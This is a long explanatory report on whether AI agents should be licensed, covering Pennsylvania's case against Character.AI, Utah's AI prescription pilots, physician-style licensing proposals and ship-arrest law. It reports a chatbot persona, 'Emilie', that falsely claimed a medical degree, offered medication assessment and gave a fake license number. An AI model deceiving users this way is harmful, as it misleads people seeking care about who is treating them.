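# Should an AI agent hold a license in its own name, and what would licensing it accomplish?

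## What a license does and who can hold one

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The authority that grants it attaches conditions and can suspend or revoke it. Governments license doctors, lawyers, pilots and insurance sellers, and they keep registers of companies, ships and aircraft. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and use tools to act on the world without a person approving each step. They have begun to do some of the work that these licenses cover. Should an agent hold a license in its own name, or should only the people and companies that build and use it hold licenses?

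Pennsylvania faced a version of this question in 2026 over "Emilie", one of the invented personalities that users talk to on the website and app Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a state investigator's conversation with the chatbot. He searched for "psychiatry", picked Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", and typed that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and seven years of practice, and gave a Pennsylvania license number, PS306189, which is not valid. By mid-April users had interacted with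 Emilie about 45,500 times.

The investigator was posing as a patient, but Pennsylvania's statute does not require the board to show that anyone was harmed. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit that does allege harm. The parents of a woman with epilepsy claim that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that kept her alive.

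When a doctor gives dangerous advice, the state can suspend or revoke the doctor's license. Here the state had no license to revoke, because neither Emilie nor Character Technologies, Inc., the company behind the site, held one. The board therefore sued the company for an injunction, a court order to stop. Under the statute, such an order lasts "unless and until he has been duly licensed", a condition that fits a person better than a software company.

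Suing the company has its own difficulties. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On December 2 it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the platform and its AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, and would keep the site running with users' existing characters (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which has set a hearing for December 7 and 8. If the sale goes through, the company that Pennsylvania sued will no longer run the software that posed as a psychiatrist. Chatbots on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania medical license numbers, according to White's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (2026). The state can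 go after the buyer and the other operators too, but it has to start again with each.

### The four jobs of a license

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission traced licensing to a 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a license to transfer crown lands, and to an English act of 1552, which required one to run an alehouse. He wrote that a license keeps out everyone who lacks it and puts duties on everyone who has it.

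He was writing about a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a federal agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". That license would control who may build the most powerful AI models, while a license for an agent would specify what work one AI system may do, for whom, and with how much supervision.

In a modern profession, a license does four things. It screens people at entry, usually by examination. It limits what the holder may do, which professions call the scope of practice. It records who is responsible, so that a patient or a court can find that person. And the regulator can take it away, which is the basis of discipline.

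In a Utah pilot program, all four apply to an AI system that has no license. Since January 2026 the state has let a company, Doctronic, use a chatbot to renew prescriptions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and can then send the renewal to a local pharmacy. To allow this, Utah relaxed its rules on professional licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore.

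The waiver came with conditions, which do much the same work as a license:

- Screening: medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch, and the system then goes through a kind of probation, as the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains. In Phase One a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In Phase Two the physician checks soon afterwards, and in Phase Three only a random sample.
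- Scope: the system may renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.
- Record: the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) names the company as the party "fully responsible" for monitoring and operation. Users must see the company's name and contact details, and learn how to complain to the state, before the chatbot takes up their request. Each month the company reports how often its AI and the physicians agreed.
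- Discipline: the state can demand a plan to fix a failure, and can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the program only after it went live, asked the state to use the last of these and suspend the program immediately. The eleven members who signed the letter argued that each refill calls for a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and drug interactions. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision. The refusal stood because the board's role is advisory. In this case the state could have stopped the program by canceling its contract with the company, because one company ran one program.

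### Who and what holds licenses now

The most familiar kind of license belongs to a person. For example, the same doctor takes the examination, treats the patient, loses the license after misconduct and pays damages.

Firms hold licenses too. In insurance, both individual sellers and the agencies that employ them need licenses. A firm cannot take an exam the way a person can, so regulators examine its people and hold the firm responsible for supervising them.

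Some permissions attach to things. A ship is registered under its own name. An American aircraft has an airworthiness certificate, which passes to the buyer when the plane is sold. A toy can need approval too. A former FCC chairman recalls that the talking doll Tickle Me Elmo had to meet the commission's standards because it gave off a weak radio signal. In each case, inspectors examine the object and may ground or ban it, while a person or company owns it and pays for any harm it causes.

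A company holds the permit for a driverless car, though the machine does the driving, and Utah's arrangement with Doctronic is structured the same way.

### The parties behind an AI agent

Software adds some parties that have no close match among doctors or ships. The terms below recur in every proposal.

- Model: the trained network on which agents run. One model can power millions of agents. Users have created more than eighteen million characters on Character.AI, and they talk to all of them through the company's language model.
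- Instance: one running copy of a model, with its own task and memory. Two people chatting with Emilie at the same moment are using two instances.
- Developer and deployer: the developer builds the model or agent, and the deployer puts it to work. Character Technologies was both. A bank that runs a customer-service agent on another company's model is only a deployer.
- Principal: the person or organization for whom an agent acts. If an agent books a flight for a traveler, the traveler is the principal. In Utah the patient starts the conversation, but the chatbot does Doctronic's work, so the company is the better candidate.
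- Legal person: anyone or anything that the law lets hold rights and duties, own property and be sued. A human is one, and so is a company. Emilie is not.

Emilie is a borderline agent because it only produces text. Utah's chatbot comes closer to being an agent because its output can lead to someone getting medicine. It does not meet the definition while a physician approves each renewal, but it would in Phase Three.

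Pennsylvania's board might have wanted to stop one character, every character on the site that plays a doctor, the model underneath them, or the company that ran the site. If it stopped only the one character, the model would answer as a psychiatrist again once a user wrote a new one.

### Three meanings of "in its own name"

People who ask for agents to be licensed in their own name can mean quite different things by it, and their disagreement is often about which one is meant.

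In the mildest version of licensing, a register lists the agent and links it to a person or company, who holds the permission and answers for what the agent does. Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* sketches such a system for agents that spend money or sign contracts. It would work like a credit card. An owner proves to a licensing body that she is a legal person, her agent gets a license traceable to her, and an airline checks that license before it sells the agent a ticket. If the agent books the wrong flight, she pays. A company with 100,000 agents would need only a corporate license covering those that handle large sums or negotiate outside the firm.

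In a stronger version, the regulator suspends the agent itself. As with a grounded aircraft, the owner still owns the agent and pays for the harm, but the suspension follows the agent wherever it goes. If a regulator could have suspended Emilie, or the model behind it, in this way, a ban could have survived the bankruptcy sale. Bovell's scheme includes a limited form of this, since her licensing body could shut down an agent that hackers had taken over.

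In the strongest version, the agent is a legal person that owns the license and pays for breaches with its own money. A licensing board cannot create this arrangement by opening a new register, because a legislature would first have to make the agent a legal person or give it a company to act through.

An agent that owned its license would also be listed in a registry and subject to regulation, but an agent can be listed and regulated without owning a license. A registry does not require anyone to accept that software can be a person, so objecting to AI personhood is not a reason to oppose a registry.

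Utah did not license the AI in its own name in any of the three senses. Its agreement is with Doctronic, LLC. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, blurred the three senses when he told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He is right that the state let software do some of a doctor's work. He does not oppose AI prescribing, provided that the AI has to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors, who train and take tests for years before they get a license.

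### The gap in laws written for humans

Much of the pressure for agent licenses comes from the wording of existing statutes. In insurance, for example, every state requires a "person" to hold a license before selling, soliciting or negotiating insurance, according to *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*, an analysis by the American law firm Husch Blackwell. Iowa's chapter on the *Licensing of Insurance Producers* states that "'Person' means an individual or a business entity." Software is neither, so read literally, the requirement does not apply to an AI system, even one doing work that a human seller could not lawfully do without a license.

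In the law firm's example, a driver asks a general AI platform about car insurance and gets back advice to collect quotes from several insurers, a comparison tool, a note on low-mileage discounts and some suggestions from a Reddit post. For the firm, the first question such a platform raises is whether state law permits even this modest help.

In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Important Perspective for Insurance Agents* (2018), the consultant Chris Burand warned of a bill that would require only "natural" persons to hold a license, leaving AI insurance sellers with no professional standard of care. He did not name the bill, so his article is better evidence of this concern than of the law.

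The gap is narrower than the definition alone suggests, because a business entity usually operates the software. Husch Blackwell's *Deploying AI as a Tool for Your Insurance Business* advises that licensed firms and individuals cannot delegate their licensed duties to an AI, and that they remain liable. The remaining gap is the unlicensed operator whose general-purpose chatbot ends up giving regulated advice. That operator can argue that it sold nothing and treated nobody.

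Pennsylvania's suit directly challenges that argument. The Medical Practice Act forbids "any person" to practice medicine without a license, and Governor Josh Shapiro's administration reads this as covering any individual or entity. Its petition therefore alleges that the company itself practiced medicine through its AI system. The National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) calls the case an early test of how licensing laws apply to chatbots. If courts accept the state's theory, they can close much of the gap by holding the company responsible, without licensing any agent.

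Even then, the same laws that fail to bind software would still shut it out. State and federal rules reserve prescribing for licensed medical professionals, and a chatbot that could renew prescriptions safely has no licensing exam to take. States have responded differently. Utah keeps granting exceptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state let a second company, Nolla Health, use AI to write first-time acne prescriptions under physician oversight. According to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have banned AI therapy chatbots. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills that would license AI medical services.

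## Licensing the agent like a doctor

The most detailed plan for licensing AI systems as professionals comes from medicine. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) argue that regulators should license general-purpose AI much as they license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Bressman, a physician, has remarked that Utah in effect gave a medical license to something that is not human.

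### Why device approval fits general-purpose AI badly

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats much medical software as a medical device. The manufacturer states what its product is for, and the agency reviews whether the product does that safely. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, most of which do one narrow task, such as classifying high-risk lung lesions.

A general-purpose model has no single job to review, since the same system may interpret a lab result, suggest an antibiotic dose and answer a patient's message. It may also have several makers. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a post from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, one company may build the model, another may train it further for medical use, and others may add plug-ins. No one is then clearly accountable to the regulator.

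Licensing is an older answer to a similar problem. Nobody can list in advance every decision a doctor will make, so states examine doctors on a sample of what they need to know, require some years of supervised work, and can discipline them afterwards. Bressman and his coauthors compare today's worries about AI with worries about medicine in the late nineteenth century, when doctors' training varied widely and patients bought quack remedies. Today's worries are hallucinations (confident false statements) and performance that drifts over time.

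Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal took the same view of device rules in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026. They wrote that these rules "are ill equipped" to judge generative AI in the clinic, and that oversight should resemble the training and certification of clinicians (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Patel directs digital health strategy and regulation at Google, one of the companies such a system would regulate.

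### How the license would work

The scheme follows a clinician's career, and Penn LDI pairs each step with its human counterpart.

1. The AI takes "AI national board examinations", which test it on competencies that the regulator has defined beforehand. These replace the medical degree and the human board exams.
2. It then serves a "residency". Hospitals with AI expertise and national accreditation run it in a supervised pilot, as teaching hospitals do with new doctors.
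3. It receives a scope of practice. The license names the functions that the AI may perform, the patients it may serve and how independently it may act. It also tells clinicians how to supervise each function. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants already work under agreements of this kind.
4. Each hospital decides which privileges to grant. A licensed surgeon cannot walk into any hospital and operate, because the hospital first decides which procedures to allow. In the same way, a hospital's AI committee would choose what the system may do there, within its licensed scope. The committee would track the results and could withdraw a privilege or switch the model off.
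5. Every year the AI takes updated tests again for each competency, and the board reviews reports on how it has performed with patients.
6. A digital board hears complaints. It can put the system on probation, demand a patch or extra guardrails, and suspend or revoke the license. It also keeps a public database of disciplined models, similar to the National Practitioner Data Bank, to which boards report action against human clinicians.
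7. Liability depends on autonomy. The supervising clinician and the hospital are liable when the license is restricted or the function is risky. Developers become liable as the AI works more independently, for example on lower-risk tasks.

Ideally, a new federal board would run all this. Alternatively, existing bodies could share the work. The FDA would assess systems before they reach the market, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards would handle discipline.

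Licensing the agent, rather than its developer, would make it easier for a board to bar one model from one task in every hospital without closing the company or affecting its other products. A hospital thinking of buying the model could also look up its record, much as it now checks a surgeon's.

The liability rule is less convincing. The AI would gain independence first on low-risk tasks, so developers would pay mainly where the stakes are small. Doctors and hospitals would keep paying for dangerous mistakes by a system they did not build.

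### Support and doubts

The journal published the proposal with an editorial by three editors of JAMA journals, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025). The editors call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and accept much of its reasoning. They write that a generative model's errors can resemble a clinician's lapses of judgment or gaps in knowledge because its outputs are probabilistic. They also like the flexibility of a license and the repeated evaluation that comes with it.

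Their doubts are about how licensing would work in practice. They think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools, but a central regulator would probably still have to assess general-purpose models for potential harm before anyone used them. They call the question of who takes responsibility for the AI's decisions, and who pays for its errors, "thorny". They also doubt that medical boards, which are used to judging clinicians, could develop the expertise to judge AI. This last doubt is serious, because much of the appeal of licensing is that the institutions already exist. Bressman's digital board could hire the right experts, but it would be a new agency.

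Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel also endorsed the idea and made it more specific in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in JAMA in April 2026. Their framework is meant for AI agents that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out without human supervision.

Their argument starts from the shortage of doctors. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI that helps doctors work faster can add only a limited amount of care, because the number of doctors is limited, and that having them see more patients may worsen burnout. He thinks only AI that handles a defined part of care by itself can make up for tens of thousands of missing physicians.

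Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. Before working there, the AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams, though passing exams doesn't prove that it can treat patients safely. It would then work in the clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first license might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The license would expire after a year or two unless the regulator renewed it.

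Bergman and his coauthors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. Its certification would bind the states, but they would still set rules on scope of practice and supervision.

Bressman's plan would license the base model and have each hospital control its local use, while Bergman would license a system for a particular setting, because he thinks the risk to patients arises where a clinic uses the model. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system. Its vendor's favorable reports did not guarantee that it would work well on another hospital's patients.

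Emanuel went further in August 2026, when he, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health technology executive Neal Khosla argued in JAMA that AI already beats physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They also claimed that keeping a human in the loop may make care worse, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. If they are right, a long period of human review would be worse for patients, and a regulator would have to decide when to end it. Two of the three work in businesses that could gain from that conclusion. According to Dinsmore, the American Medical Association instead wants AI to support physicians, and objects that Utah's system lacks the full clinical context and accountability to decide refills by itself.

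### Bills that would make AI a prescriber

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human approval. Bressman and colleagues think letting AI practice independently "may still be a stretch".

Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025. It would add AI to the practitioners who may prescribe under federal drug law, provided that a state statute authorizes the system to prescribe and the FDA has cleared, approved or otherwise authorized it. The bill leaves examinations, residency and disciplinary boards to the states. It keeps the FDA's device review, which Bressman and his coauthors think fits badly. As of summer 2026 the bill had not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

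Utah's pilots have gone ahead without it. Utah could waive only its own prescribing rules, not federal ones, but the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Some model bills written for state legislatures would create an actual license. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would set up a Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice, with separate licenses for informational and autonomous systems. The board would need a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market, so just over a third of its members could block a new safety limit. A similar bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the *Clinical AI Services Act*, would make autonomous clinical AI "an independent, new class of healthcare provider" and treat it as a professional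 service instead of a federally regulated device. ALEC's version offers developers a way around the FDA's review before launch, which Bressman and his coauthors would keep.

### Doctronic and the refill pilots

Utah has tested several parts of the Bressman scheme through temporary agreements with companies. It signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it in January.

Doctronic's AI checks the patient's identity and the national pharmacy database Surescripts, and asks for a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. It also asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent lab tests. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, or conflicting information, it passes the case to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also send it to a Doctronic physician.

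The three phases of physician review serve the same purpose as a residency. Under the original agreement from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Phase One would cover the first 250 patients and Phase Two the next 1,000. In Phase Three, physicians would check 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first step. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves forward separately, only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. The separation matters because a regulator could infer little about blood thinners from a good record on allergy tablets.

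The evidence that the AI was good enough to start came mainly from the company. Its proposal cited a study, co-written by Doctronic's chief executive, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. When experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed, they judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them. These results are encouraging, but the study compared diagnoses in urgent care, while in the pilot the AI decides whether people with chronic conditions should stay on their drugs. Matching the clinician is also an imperfect measure, since the clinician can be wrong.

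The state's own findings are thinner. After about three months, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page gave these results:

- Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.
- Where the AI and a physician disagreed, the company's analysis rated the risk between none and "minor-to-moderate".
- Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.
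- The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients.

The page does not give the rate at which physicians agreed with the AI, although the company must include it in its monthly reports. The pilot was still in Phase One then, so the record so far covers the AI and its reviewers together and provides little evidence of how the AI would do alone.

### The medical board's objection

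In its April letter asking for a halt, the Utah Medical Licensing Board warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without a proper assessment may stay on outdated or poorly chosen drugs for months or years. The board also wrote that the state had let "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to have medical professionals review such proposals first.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied that there had been a medical review before launch, that the state had no financial interest in any company, and that state law requires letters like this one to come out of public meetings. They invited the board to look at the data on how often physicians agreed with the AI. In July the board still wanted the pilot halted (Constantin 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*).

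The objection still changed the pilot. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) dated May 6, the AI office considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's full health record. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient picked up but leaves out information such as kidney function, blood pressure trends and a doctor's notes. The office conceded that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and that it record why they decline. It reasoned that many ordinary refills also go through without a full record, and that about a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

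The memorandum did call for firmer limits on particular drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, from a list of about 190 approved drugs. For three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding, it recommended that the AI ask about warning signs before each refill and send any patient who reported one to a physician. Flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, have since come off the list.

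The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company told users that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for AI renewals, because the company was in practice exercising the clinical judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims.

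The state has since signed refill agreements with two more companies, August AI and Legion Health. Legion's AI renews a limited set of psychiatric drugs. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reports that the AI must match physicians in over 98% of its first 250 cases and in 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 12 months ended in October 2026. According to the state's FAQ, the office decides whether to continue, but the FAQ doesn't list a decision.

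### Do doctors review the acne prescriptions?

The agreement with Nolla Health, which the company announced on October 5, goes further than the refill pilots because Nolla's AI diagnoses acne and recommends a first prescription. Prices start at $4.99 a month.

Bruce reported that the AI works under physician oversight, while Vohnoutka (2026), in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, emphasized the doctor's absence. Both are accurate, because the patient does not have to see a doctor but doctors do see the prescription.

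The state's FAQ sets out three stages:

| Stage | Who checks the AI's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Two independent Utah physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Physicians check at least 10% each month, plus every case with an adverse event or a clinical disagreement |

To leave stage 1, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a patient the system should not treat. Doctors now approve every acne prescription, but they will stop doing so if the pilot goes well.

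The AI may prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must turn away or refer anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to full physician review.

The newer agreement also reflects the trouble over Doctronic's terms. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs and requires it to show the state its user terms before launch.

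### Who holds the permission in Utah

In every pilot, the company holds the permission. Doctronic may authorize renewals "using its artificial intelligence technology", so the law treats the AI as the company's instrument. The acne agreement is with Magic Health, Inc. and its subsidiary, which trade as Nolla Health. Each agreement covers one named company, one product and one set of tasks. According to the state's FAQ, even the company does not receive a license to practice medicine. Doctronic cannot transfer its permission without the state's written consent.

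Every prescription also goes out under a human physician's license and provider number, including those in the later stages that no physician will have looked at beforehand. The FAQ describes the licensing standards for these clinicians as "untouched", but in the Doctronic agreement the state promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient or another provider, though patients can still sue.

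The promise weakens the claim that an accountable practitioner stands behind every order, though few doctors would lend their names without it. If the AI renews a drug in Phase Three that it should have stopped, it has no license to lose, and the state has agreed not to act against the doctor's. The state can cancel its agreement with Doctronic, but that would not stop other states from letting the same system prescribe. The best argument for the Bressman proposal is that its board could act against the system itself.

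### The license that the proposal needs

The proposal by Bressman and his coauthors does not require the AI to be a legal person. The developer would get the license for the base model (Trang, 2025, *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*). Clinicians, hospitals and developers pay for harm, so the AI would not need money or property of its own.

However, a register that only linked each model to its developer would be too weak, because the board has to be able to test a particular model, limit what it does, and suspend it. The proposal therefore needs the version of "in its own name" that works like grounding an aircraft. The suspension applies to the AI system, but a company owns the system, and humans and companies pay.

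ALEC's bill sounds closer to granting the AI personhood because it calls the AI an independent provider, and it also provides for state-funded reimbursement. But unless a legislature also made the AI a legal person, a company would have to own the account that receives the money.

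## Treating the agent like a ship that can be arrested

In the medical proposals, a developer, hospital or clinician pays when the AI harms a patient. But a court may be unable to find anyone behind some AI agents. Maritime law has long dealt with out-of-reach owners by letting people with certain claims sue the ship itself. A court officer then holds the ship in port until someone guarantees payment or the court sells it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed that courts treat some AI agents similarly.

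### Registration and arrest

Registering a ship with a country gives the ship that country's nationality and the right to fly its flag. The register records the ship's name and owner. The flag country sets safety standards, has inspectors check the ship, and issues the certificates it must carry. Owners can often choose a country where they neither live nor do business. A seagoing merchant ship may change its name, owner and flag several times, but it keeps one identification number for life.

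Registration and certificates are the closest thing a ship has to a license. Arrest is a separate matter. A court arrests a ship to secure a claim for money, whereas port authorities detain one because it is unsafe. Arrest does not depend on registration either. Singapore's High Court ruled that the Eco Spark, a vessel with retractable legs, was a ship that creditors could arrest. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, the court treated registration and flag as relevant but not decisive. A legislature could likewise register AI agents without letting courts arrest them, or the other way round.

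Lawyers call a suit against a ship an action in rem, Latin for "against a thing". A suit against a person is in personam. A typical action in rem goes through these steps:

1. Lien. Certain events, such as a collision or a failure to pay the crew, create a maritime lien, which is a privileged claim on the ship itself. As Anderson (2023) explains in *The Sea Corporation*, the lien arises at once, needs no filing, and stays with the ship even if an innocent buyer acquires it. Some other claims allow arrest without a lien.
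2. Arrest. The claimant asks the court for a warrant, and a marshal fixes it to the ship. The ship may not leave without the court's permission.
3. Appearance and security. The owner comes to court and provides security, which is a guarantee of payment, often from its insurer. The ship can then sail. An arrested owner may be in a hurry: one June 2024 case in the Federal Court of Australia's *Admiralty & Maritime Cases* concerned a party boat with a charter about to start. The court let it trade, on conditions, while the two sides settled the security.
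4. Judgment. The court decides whether the claim is good. If no owner has appeared, the claimant can collect only from the ship.
5. Sale. If nobody pays, the court sells the ship and divides the money among the creditors. The buyer takes it free of the old liens.

Owners have a strong reason to provide security early, because a ship in port earns nothing and still costs money.

### Is the defendant the ship or its owner?

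American courts treat the ship itself as the wrongdoer. The classic case is *The China*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1868. New York law required the China, a British steamship leaving for Liverpool, to take a licensed pilot. The pilot steered so badly that the China hit and sank a brig, the Kentucky. The owners argued that it would be unjust to make them answer for a pilot the law had forced on them. The court agreed that they'd had no real choice but still held the ship liable. It reasoned that this liability came from maritime law and did not depend on the rule that makes employers answer for their employees.

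English courts had already taken the opposite view, that if the owners were not liable for a compulsory pilot's mistake, the ship was not liable either.

The modern English position comes from the case *The Indian Grace (No 2)*. In 1987 a ship carrying munitions for the Indian government had a fire in one hold, and part of the cargo went overboard. India sued the shipping company abroad for the missing cargo and won about £7,200. Before that court ruled, India also sued in England for about £2.6 million, the value of everything in the hold, and later served this claim on another of the company's ships. The company's insurer provided security and that ship was free to go, according to Casemine's *Republic of India and Others v. India Steamship Company Ltd*, a summary of the case. An English statute stops a claimant who has won a judgment abroad from suing the same party in England over the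 same matter. India argued that the parties were different because the defendant was the company abroad and the ship in England. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the company, as the ship's owner, was the real defendant in both cases and dismissed the larger claim.

On this view, arrest is a way to make the owner appear in court. Some judges disagree, including the Australian judge James Allsop, who rejected the English reasoning in 2006 (Cremean, 2024, *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam*). Allsop held that the action is against the ship, and warned that equating it with a suit against the owner could make it "a dangerous lottery" for people with just claims. Cremean wants Australia to drop its general rule that a ship cannot be liable unless its owner is.

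The choice matters for AI when nobody can identify an agent's owner or hold the owner liable. If arrest only serves to bring an owner to court, it does little for the victim in such a case. Under the American theory, the victim could still claim whatever the agent holds.

Treating the agent like a ship would also matter when the agent has an owner. In a 1901 case, the US Supreme Court wrote that a ship is liable for the negligence of anyone "lawfully in possession of her", including someone who has chartered it. By analogy, if a company hired out an agent to a bank and the bank misused it, the victim could take the agent's funds even though they belonged to the company. The agent's funds would also be liable if the law required it to follow the orders of a licensed human supervisor, like the pilot in *The China*, and those orders caused the harm.

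Owners would probably find this unfair, but the victim could collect without first working out whether the developer, the deployer or the supervisor was to blame. The companies could argue about that among themselves afterwards.

The American rule would not cover hijacked agents, because a hijacker, like a ship thief, is not lawfully in possession. Cremean notes that without this limit, an owner could get a stolen ship back burdened with liens. The limit is reasonable for ships, but hackers could well be a common cause of harm by AI agents, and their victims would have no claim on the agent's funds.

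### How liens turned ships into something like companies

Anderson, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that the maritime lien did for ships what incorporation did for firms. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most businesses were partnerships, and a partner's personal creditors could force the business to liquidate. Incorporation prevents this by protecting the firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors, which economists call entity shielding.

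Ships had a version of this creditor priority much earlier. Suppose a merchant owned a ship and went bankrupt through bad investments on land. The sailors, the repair yard and anyone the ship had run into would have liens on the ship, so they would collect from it before the merchant's other creditors. Newer liens could rank equal to older ones or ahead of them, so a yard in a foreign port could safely repair a ship that already had liens on it. Investors could also sell their shares in a ship without affecting the liens. Courts and merchants developed this system over centuries, without a government having to charter each ship.

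Anderson cites an American case in which a lien on a fishing vessel extended to its fishing permit. This may be the closest existing parallel to an agent with a license in its own name, because the permit goes with the vessel and creditors can claim it, although people own both the vessel and the permit.

A creditor could sue a ship under the ship's own name, but ships had no matching right to sue. In 1869 the Supreme Court refused to let a steamboat bring a case under its own name.

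A legislature could create a similar lien for AI agents without turning them into companies. It could give anyone an agent harms first claim on the money in the agent's accounts, ahead of the owner's lenders. Anderson thinks maritime law is better than corporate law here because it puts accident victims and employees ahead of creditors who chose to do business with the ship. The lien would also survive a change of owner. If a lien had covered Emilie, the chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist, a patient's claim could have followed the software to a new owner, unless the bankruptcy court sold it free of such claims.

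### The agent that outlives its owner

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, make the best-known argument for applying ship law to AI. They imagine an agent designed to earn enough to pay its own server costs. Its owner dies, but it keeps running for years and then harms someone. The victim looks for a responsible person and finds none.

The same thing could happen with an agent that people value. If traders got used to letting one agent settle a certain kind of dispute, they might keep using it after its owner was gone. The agent or the world around it might later change, and its decisions could become harmful. In other cases, a living owner might hide behind anonymous shell companies or a decentralized network.

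The DeepMind researchers compare this with shipping. Ships can do immense harm, and their owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies in countries that will not cooperate. According to them, courts treated the ship itself as a person so that there would always be a defendant to punish. The researchers would do the same for agents with no identifiable owner, by requiring them to register as legal persons.

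Rivalry between English courts is another part of the history. In *The Indian Grace*, Lord Steyn explained that rival courts used to issue orders stopping the Admiralty Court from hearing suits against people, but could not stop suits against ships. Admiralty lawyers therefore had a reason to call the ship the defendant, wherever its owner lived. Still, the worry about unreachable owners is old. William Evarts, the lawyer for the sunken brig in *The China*, argued that with a claim on the ship, victims did not have to depend on finding the individuals at fault or on their ability to pay. Anderson also thinks the rules survived because they were useful, even if some of them began in a quarrel between courts.

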